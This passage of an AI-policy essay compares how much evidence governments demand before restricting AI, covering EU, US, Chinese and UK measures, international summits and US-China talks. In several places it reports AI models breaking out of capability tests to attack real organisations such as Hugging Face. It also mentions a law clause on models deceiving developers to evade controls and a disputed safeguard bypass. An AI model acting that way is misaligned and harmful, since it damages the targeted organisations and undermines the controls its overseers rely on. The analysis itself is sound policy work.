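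Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that the available evidence is biased towards inaction because companies choose what to disclose, some harms are harder to measure than others, and unprecedented disasters leave no record. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded, nine successful launches had encouraged engineers to neglect warnings. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent years calling for more research to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues also pointed out that five of the 17 signatories of the statement by Bommasani and colleagues had industry ties that the statement did not list.

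Those ties are a reason to read the statement carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong. The statement also recommends much more than delay, including transparency requirements, possibly a register of capable models, systems for reporting harm, and an agreed plan that links specific findings to specific policies. Casper and colleagues found the plan's milestones too vague, which is a fair complaint because the statement sets no deadline and does not say who should do the work.

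The two groups agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from process rules, which govern the procedures developers follow. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 aims for such rules, including registering models, testing by outsiders, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Several of these also appear in some form in the earlier statement.

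The numbers for state B support the point on which they agree. At a 15% chance of danger, B should still refuse to restrict AI. If a process rule could settle whether the danger was real, B would restrict AI only if it was, and would then gain 400. That gain averages 60, so B should pay up to that much for the evidence, even though it would not pay 100 for the restriction. The evidence is worth less in practice, because real tests are less conclusive and their results have to arrive before the harm. But registration and incident reports also cost far less than a restriction.

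Newsom's own advisers took a similar position. After the veto, he set up a working group whose leaders included Fei-Fei Li, who had signed the statement by Bommasani and colleagues. The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence, along with observed harm. A government that accepts this definition can't dismiss a danger merely because it hasn't caused harm yet.

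The two groups would still disagree about substantive rules. Neither says how much evidence would justify one, and they might classify the same rule differently. A requirement to test a model before release is a process rule if the developer may release the model whatever the result, but a substantive rule if a bad result blocks the release. Some companies oppose reporting rules because they expect stricter rules to follow. Casper and colleagues reply that this would be evidence-based policy, because the stricter rules would follow from what governments had learnt.

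In February 2025, they judged that the European Union had fully adopted nine of their 15 aims, China three, and Britain and the United States one each. Their case for process rules has since become stronger, as the most informative incidents of 2026 are public only because developers and AISI chose to disclose them. But they also assumed that these rules have little downside, and the incidents are evidence against that, because the models that attacked real organisations were taking tests meant to measure their dangerous abilities. A rule that requires more testing should therefore also require testers to limit internet access and watch each test as it runs, as AISI now plans to do.

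## How much proof do the main governments ask for before restricting AI?

No government publishes how much evidence it needs before restricting AI, so outsiders have to infer it from rules and decisions. Speeches are a poor guide. President Trump called AI risks a "hoax" in September 2026 (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Three months earlier, his Commerce Department had ordered an American company to cut off foreign users of its two most powerful models because of a danger that the company disputed.

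### Duties that start before any harm

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test the models for dangers, reduce the dangers they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The legal definition of systemic risk includes "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health and safety, so these duties can apply before any harm occurs.

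Assessing every model for such effects would be slow, so under the act officials presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations to train it (European Commission, *Article 51*). The Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate other models, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel.

The developer then carries the burden of proof. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It may offer "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception, but the duties apply if these don't persuade the Commission. Showing that safeguards reduce the risk is not enough, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge.

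The number of operations used to train a model is weak evidence of danger, since it doesn't indicate whether the model would help anyone make a weapon. But developers know the number before release and can't easily dispute it. Weak evidence also seems reasonable here because exceeding the threshold triggers testing and paperwork, not a ban. California and South Korea set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. Qiao and colleagues prefer to define the most advanced AI by its capabilities rather than by a fixed number. Their definition would not go out of date as training methods improve, but someone would have to test a model to know whether the rules covered it.

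A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can meet the European duties. It names four areas of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control. Companies that sign it must decide in advance what level of risk they would find unacceptable. European legislators therefore chose what evidence triggers the duties but left developers much of the decision about when to hold back a model.

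China also requires proof from developers before release, but mostly about the content a model produces. Since 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. Under a technical standard from 2024, testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The risks listed in the standard are mostly content risks, from subversion to discrimination.

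There is no comparable public pass mark for AI help with weapons or hacking. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in 2025, covers those dangers and the loss of human control, but only as guidance. President Xi Jinping said in Washington in September 2026 that AI must remain "always under human control" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). So far, Chinese developers face much more exact tests of what their chatbots say than of whether people can control them.

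### Reports that wait for harm

Lawmakers have mostly asked for a lot of evidence before requiring companies to report an incident, even though reporting costs them far less than withdrawing a model. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that all four kinds of "serious incident" in the EU AI Act require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for breaches of fundamental rights. The other three are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment.

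California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed a year after vetoing a stricter bill, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The theft of a model's weights qualifies only if it leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, can qualify without causing death or injury if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

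New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, twice California's figure, or $1 billion in damage. But a developer would have had to report a theft of weights or a serious failure of safety controls if the incident gave demonstrable evidence that such harm had become more likely. The bill would have produced more reports than California's law despite its higher casualty figure, because nobody had to be hurt first. Governor Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to rewrite it to follow California's law more closely. The rewritten law, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report.

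Both states' rules may not last. The White House has proposed that Congress override state AI laws, although Congress had not done so by July 2026, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

The break-ins by AI models in the summer of 2026 show what these triggers can miss. Nobody reported a death or injury, so probably only the deception clause in California's definition could have applied. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learnt of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the act covers these incidents. The act mainly covers models on the European market, and these models were being tested.

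The Commission needs much less evidence to ask questions. On 2 August 2026 it gained enforcement powers, including fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews.

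Stronger measures require more proof. Before ordering a developer to reduce a risk, the European Commission must evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict or recall a model, though a spokesman said it would do so only "in extreme cases" (KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The burden of proof therefore moves from the developer to the Commission as the measures become harsher. The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 people (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), so the Commission could probably build such a case against only a few models a year.

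### Voluntary rules and a sudden order in Washington

On 21 May 2026 Trump refused to sign an order on reviewing advanced models, saying it might get in the way of America's lead over China. He signed a version on 2 June without a ceremony. Under that order, federal agencies may examine a model for up to 30 days before release if its developer agrees (O'Brien 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The agencies use a classified test of hacking ability to choose which models qualify, so outsiders can't see the threshold. The order also specifies that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

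Ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to similar effect, ordering Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

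The two sides disagreed about the evidence. According to David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, a partner that both sides trusted had demonstrated a way around Fable 5's safeguards that could help make a cyber weapon work, and Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had revealed a few minor flaws that people already knew about and that other public models could find without any bypass.

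The main question is how much risk Fable 5 added beyond that of rival models. If Anthropic was right, removing it achieved almost nothing because attackers could switch to a rival's model, but if Sacks was right, each day of delay gave attackers an ability they would otherwise have lacked. Outsiders can't settle this, since the government did not publish its order and Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the flaw. Anthropic also doubts that any developer can currently block every bypass. If so, a rule that justifies withdrawing a model after one successful bypass could stop nearly every release. The government reportedly did not plan to apply that rule to other models with similar hacking abilities.

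Officials lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic then offered to let the government test future models before release. The review in Trump's June order was still voluntary, but developers had now seen what might happen to a company that disappointed the administration.

In late September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of checks: internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. The companies also promised to ensure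 that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, which suggests that the summer's incidents influenced the text.

The companies later agreed to form the team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies accepted the accord, a process rule, without any official finding of danger. Trump called it morally binding, but no auditor's finding, however alarming, would legally oblige anyone to stop a release.

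### Restrictions aimed at a rival

The US government has asked for less evidence when the restriction targets China. In August 2022 the Commerce Department told Nvidia to stop selling its most powerful AI chips there without a licence, citing the risk of military use. Wider controls followed in October and took effect within days, before the public could comment.

There was some evidence, but it was thin. That year researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology searched Chinese military purchasing records and found 97 AI chips, nearly all of American design. This showed that the military bought such chips, but not that losing them would weaken it much. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the Chinese military would not rely on chips that Washington could cut off. The Commerce Department didn't have to prove otherwise, because under a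 licensing rule the seller has to persuade the government.

Then in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Evidence about the Chinese army had probably changed little, but Nvidia had spent months arguing that the ban was giving its market to Chinese competitors, so officials had a clearer picture of what it cost Americans.

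China has a similar tool. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of its app TikTok, Chinese ministries added several AI technologies, including personalised content recommendation and speech recognition, to their list of technologies that companies need a licence to export. Officials can require a licence for any technology on the list without showing that a particular export would be dangerous.

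### Countries without a threshold, and countries without the benefits

Britain produces some of the best evidence about dangerous capabilities but has no general AI law specifying what should follow from it. AISI tests models only with their developers' consent, so a developer that expects a bad result can decline. It was among the groups that tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. If AISI found a grave danger, ministers could warn the public and press the company, but to stop the release they would need a power from another law or a new one from Parliament.

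Earlier sections treated a state without leading AI companies as similar to state A, which needs little evidence because it gives up little by restricting AI. That may be wrong for many poorer countries. Suppose a country would lose 1,000 from a disaster, and a joint restriction would halve the risk. The country would lose no sales under the restriction, but it would lose cheap medical advice and tutoring worth 150. Its threshold is then 150/500, or 30%, higher than B's 20%.

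Pakistan's foreign minister warned the UN Security Council in September 2026 that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this partly as a complaint about American chip controls. At the same meeting, Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, described how his company had responded when OpenAI's models hacked it. He said that the safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team from using them to fight the attack, so the team used an open Chinese model instead. Delangue's business depends on open models, but the example shows how a restriction meant to stop attackers can also hinder defenders, including those in countries that had no part in writing it.

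### The measures compared

| Measure | Evidence required | Who carries the burden | Who mainly pays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: extra duties for powerful models | More than 10^25 training operations, or a Commission designation | The developer, to show an exception | Developers, most of them American | European Commission |
| EU: ordering a recall | Serious risk, after weaker measures (in practice, "extreme cases") | The Commission | The developer and its European users | KIberblick |
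| California: incident report | Usually actual harm | The developer reports, and the state must prove a violation | The developer | Gomez and colleagues |
| US: review before release | None, since it is voluntary | Nobody | Developers that take part | O'Brien |
| US: White House Accord | None, since it is voluntary | Nobody | The six companies | Mascellino |
| US: order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | One disputed bypass, in an unpublished order | In effect Anthropic, to have the order lifted | Anthropic and its customers | Rozenshtein |
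| US: chip controls on China | A risk of military use | The exporter | Chinese buyers and American chipmakers | US Commerce Department rules |
| China: release of a public chatbot | Pass marks in tests of content | The developer | Mostly Chinese developers | Chinese technical standard |
| China: export licences for some AI technologies | Presence on a list | The exporter | Foreign buyers and Chinese exporters | Chinese export catalogue, 2020 update |
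| Britain: AISI tests | None, since developers consent | Nobody | AISI and the developer | Anthropic |

The table shows that the ranking of governments from most to least cautious changes with the measure, so they cannot each have one fixed threshold. The EU asks for less evidence than the United States does before putting duties on developers, but the United States cut off a model on evidence that would probably not have supported a European recall. The United States also disclaimed any licensing power over AI models on 2 June, then exercised something close to one on 12 June.

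These thresholds probably belong to different offices, since a president who distrusts regulation does not think like an export-control official. If so, the state as a whole has no single threshold, and a negotiator can learn little from asking whether a government is "precautionary" about AI.

The second hypothesis, that thresholds vary with the measure and with who bears its cost, fits better. American chip controls and China's export list both require little proof, and foreigners bear much of the cost. The history of the EU act also fits. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models, at a time when France and Germany had promising developers of their own. In 2026 the EU postponed the act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. Those rules affect many European firms. It did not postpone enforcement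 against the developers of the largest models, who are mostly American. The official reason for the delay was that technical standards for the high-risk rules were not ready, which was true, so cost may be only part of the explanation.

Two rows fit less well. China's content tests burden Chinese companies, although no one has shown that a single bad answer does much damage. The simplest explanation is that China's government fears political instability more than most do, and a government needs less evidence to act when it fears a larger loss, just as it does when acting is less of a burden. The order against Anthropic hurt an American company. Officials had aimed it at foreigners, and more than 100 American companies and agencies regained access to Mythos 5 before the order was lifted for everyone, which suggests that the burden at home mattered. But Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute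 with the Pentagon, and that hostility may explain the order as much as its expected burden does. The law matters as well, since a department that can act by private letter needs less evidence in practice than one that must first persuade a court.

If the second hypothesis is right, joint limits on AI will need stronger evidence than most of the measures in the table did. Governments have accepted thin evidence mainly when the burden fell on others or was small, but a common limit on training powerful models would require the United States and China to restrict their own leading companies. Officials who accepted the evidence for restricting chip exports may therefore find the same evidence inadequate for restricting an American model.

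Ten well-known measures are a small and biased sample, and a hypothesis with several factors can be made to fit almost any table after the fact. A better test would use a random sample, as Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues did for risks. It could also check a prediction. If the hypothesis is right, governments that host European developers will press the Commission to raise the threshold of 10^25 operations as more of those developers cross it. If they defend the present threshold even when it binds their own companies, cost matters less than the table suggests.

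## What have governments agreed to do together about AI risk, and on what evidence?

Outside the European Union, whose members share a law, governments have agreed to study the risks of AI, meet about them and warn one another, but not to restrict any AI model. The Council of Europe, a human rights body, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in 2024, but it mainly protects rights and democracy and leaves each state to assess whether any use of AI needs a ban. These are roughly the agreements we would expect if governments accept weak evidence only when a measure is easy for them or burdens others. But rivalry or disbelief in the danger could have led to the same agreements.

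### Four summits

In November 2023, Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and 28 governments, including those of the United States and China, signed a declaration there that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They signed even though the evidence consisted mostly of forecasts and arguments. A British government paper described what the leading models could do and what later ones might do.

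The signatories promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, which would require very little of them. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, called for AI to stay under human control and for developing countries to have more say, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*. On the second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed with leading companies that governments should help test models before release.

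Governments came closest to a shared threshold of evidence at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Days earlier, scientists had published an interim report on the evidence, which the governments at the Bletchley summit had asked them to review. In Seoul, ministers from 27 states and the EU promised to identify the thresholds at which AI risks would be severe without safeguards. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, they named two worrying abilities, evading human oversight and helping non-state groups develop chemical or biological weapons. China did not sign.

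The Seoul ministers listed factors that a threshold might take into account, such as a model's abilities, its safeguards and its foreseeable misuse. They gave no numbers and did not say what a government should do when a model crossed a threshold. Sixteen companies went further, promising not to develop or release a model if they could not reduce its risks enough, though each company chose its own thresholds. Britain's digital secretary, Michelle Donelan, said that companies would set thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would set thresholds "where risks become severe".

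The ministers had wanted proposals ready for the next summit in Paris in February 2025. By then the scientists had published their first full report, but the Paris declaration contained no thresholds and said little about severe risks. About 60 signatories, including China and India, endorsed principles for inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government complained that the text did not adequately address national security. Refusing to sign is therefore poor evidence that a government wants more proof of danger.

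The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi followed in February 2026, two weeks after the scientists' second report. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) predicted that it would make little progress on international rules. Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a declaration that supported secure and trustworthy AI and relied on voluntary initiatives.

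| Summit | Main evidence | What governments agreed | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Forecasts and a British discussion paper | That catastrophic harm is possible, and to study it | Most countries, which Britain had not invited |
| Seoul, 2024 | Interim scientific report | To set shared risk thresholds later | China, among others |
| Paris, 2025 | First full scientific report | Principles for inclusive and sustainable AI | The United States and Britain |
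| New Delhi, 2026 | Second scientific report | Voluntary cooperation | None of the leading AI powers |

Governments' promises became vaguer over 27 months, even as the evidence became stronger. The evidence probably did not cause this, since elections had changed the governments in Washington and London, and each host chose its own agenda. But if governments had been holding back only because the evidence was weak, their promises should have become firmer.

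### Two scientific reviews

The governments at Bletchley commissioned the scientists' reports, a series called the *International AI Safety Report*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, Britain's AI Security Institute provides the staff, and about 100 experts contribute. Governments and international organisations nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers decide what to publish. They do not need the line-by-line approval that slows the climate reports, so they were also able to issue two short updates in late 2025.

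The International AI Safety Report recommends no policy because its purpose is only to summarise the evidence. Leaving policy out also helps to keep its advisory panel together, because a Chinese nominee and a European one can comment on the same account of tests of AI systems' hacking abilities without endorsing each other's laws.

The drawback is that no government has to accept the findings. A government can ignore a report its nominee only commented on more easily than a climate summary its own delegates approved. Chatham House has argued that scientist-led reviews like this one can make the subject less political and build trust between rivals. The American case suggests a limit to this, since the United States had a nominee on the panel for the first full report but not for the second, although the writers' task had hardly changed.

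In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a second review body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve as individuals. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the bargaining in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. The bloc wanted governments to guide the panel's administration and have more influence over nominations, but richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution that did not settle how the panel would get its rules. By contrast, member governments set the climate panel's rules. Four of the AI panel's members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, although nearly everyone wanted the panel to be independent of the industry.

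The panel reports every year, far more often than the climate panel, and can publish short briefs between reports with less scientific review. This speed suits AI but gives outside experts less time to catch mistakes.

In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's role.

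On 1 July the panel published its preliminary report, whose central warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Bengio, who co-chairs this panel too, said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Whether that is a reason to act depends on who has the burden of proof. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, was making a policy judgment when he urged leaders to "act together, and without delay".

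A government that distrusts Bengio would also hesitate to treat the two reviews as independent confirmation of each other.

Governments met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, so delegations had less than a week to read the report. The panel offered it as a common scientific starting point for the discussion. The General Assembly had set up the dialogue for governments to share experience and discuss cooperation outside the military field, not to negotiate rules, and no government had to respond to any particular finding. The panel will publish its next report in time for the second dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

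### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the AI talks did not continue. Donald Trump and Xi revived them in Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that they had "agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence" (Malay Mail, 2026).

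In September, days before Xi's visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York to discuss trade and AI. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the talks as candid, in-depth and constructive. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan.

On 26 September the US and Chinese governments announced that they would hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official versions of the announcement, which are nearly identical. The American version uses the administration's term "super intelligence" and schedules the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese version uses "AI" and "in November 2026". Both mention risks and benefits, but neither names a risk,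 cites any evidence or defines an incident.

A definition would have been useful that summer. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* lists models from both countries that had acted outside the limits of their tests, including Google's Gemini and Kimi-K3, from China's Moonshot. If only threats to national security count, China might never tell Washington about Moonshot's case, and the United States might never tell Beijing about OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. The announcement also leaves open who decides whether an event is an incident, how quickly they must call, and whether the other side must answer or keep the information confidential. The health regulations, by comparison, give officials four questions and a 24-hour deadline.

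*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a channel run by civilian agencies, because military contacts are more likely to break down in a political crisis. The channel would not cover attacks that are clearly hostile and attributed to a state. Civilian control seems sensible, but the exclusion will be harder to apply. In the first hours of an incident, when a call would help most, nobody may know whether a state, a criminal or a runaway test is responsible.

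On 10 November Bessent said the US and China expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would go further than a hotline, since each government would learn something about how the other looks for danger. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions of the agreement. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", which would allow it to do so in smaller ones. Bessent did not say what counts as major, or whether a person who approves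 a list of targets in a few seconds counts as involved. He also did not mention the exchange on testing in the interview, as AsiaOne reported it.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centres. Bessent told the same interviewer that American laboratories needed to keep their lead to defend against "dangerous" Chinese models.

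The two leaders are expected to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. RIA Novosti reported on 5 December that Trump expected Xi to attend (*Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). A wider agreement there looks unlikely. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and Patrick reported in July that Washington had cut back the summit's agenda (*G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, 2026).

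### Why warnings but not restrictions?

High evidence thresholds, rivalry and disbelief in the risk would each predict this record. Reports and phone lines demand little of governments. A government might accept these measures because it thinks the evidence does not yet justify more demanding ones, because they give a rival no advantage, or because it thinks the danger is imaginary and the meeting is good publicity. The overall pattern is about equally probable under each explanation, so it is weak evidence for any one over the others. Telling them apart requires cases in which they predict different behaviour.

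President Trump doubts the risks of AI more than the American government as a whole does. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) notes that he has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, but his administration proposed the alert system and cut off foreign users of two advanced models. China's record is harder to interpret. A columnist in Jewish World Review argues that China already takes the risks seriously, and reports that its researchers' monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. That increase shows researchers' interest in the subject, but the government may not share it.

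The evidence for rivalry is stronger. Trump rejected calls to slow development and wrote that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Suspicion also affects how each side interprets the other's warnings. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators attributed American interest in talks to fear of losing the race. An American warning about a dangerous capability might therefore persuade few of them. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) add that each country has its own objection to an enforceable deal. The United States gains little by binding its companies through a treaty because it can regulate them at home. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights.

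But rivalry between the United States and China cannot be the whole explanation. The governments that promised in Seoul to set risk thresholds included neither China nor Russia, and many were allies, yet they presented no thresholds in Paris. They may have feared that restricting AI work would move it to China, or been competing with one another for investment.

High thresholds could explain that failure too, since governments would have had to say in advance what evidence would make them restrict their own companies. They do not explain why the United States voted against the UN panel. A report requires almost nothing of governments, so even one that wants a great deal of proof before restricting AI should welcome it. According to Stan, Kratsios gave a different reason for American reluctance, the rejection of "a globalist scheme of control". Some American officials probably expect shared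 studies to lead to shared rules. That would give them a reason to oppose a report, and more evidence of danger would strengthen it.

Governments may also lack the staff to do more. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* accepts that distrust is fundamental but argues that leaders' promises also fail when no agency can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow through, which leaves "a channel rather than a process". *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) draws a similar lesson from the 2024 Geneva talks, which stalled, and recommends that each delegation combine senior officials with technical experts.

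The table lists evidence that would help to separate the three main explanations for one government.

| What to look for | High threshold | Rivalry | Disbelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own confidential estimate of the danger | Moderate, but too low to justify a restriction | High enough to justify a limit that both sides kept | Close to zero |
| Its response to strong new evidence when its rival has promised nothing | It restricts its companies | It adds safeguards that do not slow them | It disputes the evidence |
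| Its response to an equal limit that inspectors could check | It refuses for now | It accepts | It refuses |

The break-ins of summer 2026 came closest to the situation in the second row. Washington responded with a hotline and a voluntary accord on company safeguards, as we would expect from rivalry. But the break-ins did little lasting harm, so a government that requires strong evidence before acting could have responded the same way. Nobody has proposed an equal, verifiable limit to either government, partly because there is no agreed way to verify one.

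For the United States and China, the best explanation is probably rivalry, along with an American dislike of international control. If so, better evidence of danger will achieve less than an offer that makes a limit worthwhile for both. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations has suggested that Washington consider loosening export controls on chips in exchange for an AI safety pact, according to Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*. That would give a reluctant China a reason to agree, but China is also a military rival. MacCarthy and Schonander would limit the talks to technical practice and leave out export controls. Their approach is much more likely to survive the next quarrel, but it gives neither side a reason to accept a restriction.

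### Must there be a crisis first?

Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for the think tank Chatham House, argue that rapid progress "may only become possible" once the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. They imagine AI failures freezing financial markets, autonomous weapons crossing an agreed line, or a company losing control of a model. Their precedents include the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster, which led to conventions that Cold War tension had blocked, and the 2007–08 financial crisis, which led to stricter international rules for banks.

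The paper recommends that governments prepare now rather than wait. A crisis gives leaders a short period in which they can overcome the usual vetoes, but that period ends as attention moves on, so governments that have prepared nothing will get bad rules or none. The responses that worked best used existing institutions and expertise. The paper therefore proposes draft treaties that governments could adopt quickly, agreed descriptions of unacceptable risks, tools for shutting models down, and formal crisis powers for bodies such as AISI.

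A good deal of history supports the argument, including the health regulations, which governments rewrote after SARS. But Chernobyl supports it less than it seems to. Five months after the accident, governments adopted conventions on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and on helping the victims. A convention on reactor safety followed only in 1994, and it relies on states reviewing one another's reports, without penalties. So even a disaster that spread radiation across Europe first produced a notification trigger, and the United States and China have now agreed in outline on a trigger of that kind without a disaster.

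A crisis would also remove only some of the obstacles to cooperation between governments. It would raise their estimates of the danger, which helps if their thresholds for acting are high or they did not believe in the danger. But it might not reduce rivalry, and could make it worse if each side blamed the other's models. After COVID-19, the United States still rejected the amended health regulations and left WHO. Wilkinson and colleagues treat the pandemic as a cautionary tale for similar reasons.

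Governments have not always needed a crisis to act together. The discovery of the ozone hole was a shock and may have helped them agree on the Montreal Protocol, but the shock came from a measurement, and they acted before most of the harm had occurred. However, the treaty was a much better deal for the United States than a limit on AI so far appears to be.

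## How can governments that distrust each other share evidence?

AI companies and the security agencies that test their models hold most of the best evidence about dangerous capabilities. Suppose an American agency finds that a model can break into a certain kind of banking software. Publishing the proof would teach criminals how to do it, and showing it to China in private would give a rival the same tool. The agency will probably send a summary instead. Chinese officials can't check a summary, and they have reason to ask what the sender hopes to gain from it, so they may give it little weight.

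### Colin Powell at the Security Council

On 5 February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, tried to convince the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction. Powell played intercepted conversations, showed satellite photographs, described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, and said that every statement rested on "solid sources". The Council could not question those sources. The main source on the mobile laboratories was an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball. German intelligence had not let American intelligence officers interview him. After the invasion American searchers found no such laboratories, and in 2011 the engineer admitted inventing them.

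Powell seems to have believed the claims, so the United States needed a way to check them, as did the governments receiving them. If American analysts had been able to interview Curveball, they might have spared their government a serious mistake.

UN inspectors already working in Iraq provided a partial check. Nine days after the speech their head, Hans Blix, told the Council that the activity in one of Powell's photographs could just as easily have been routine. In March he said the remaining work would take months. Inspection can settle a dispute only if the accuser will accept a negative result, and the United States had treated the lack of finds as a sign that Iraq was good at hiding things. It invaded later that month.

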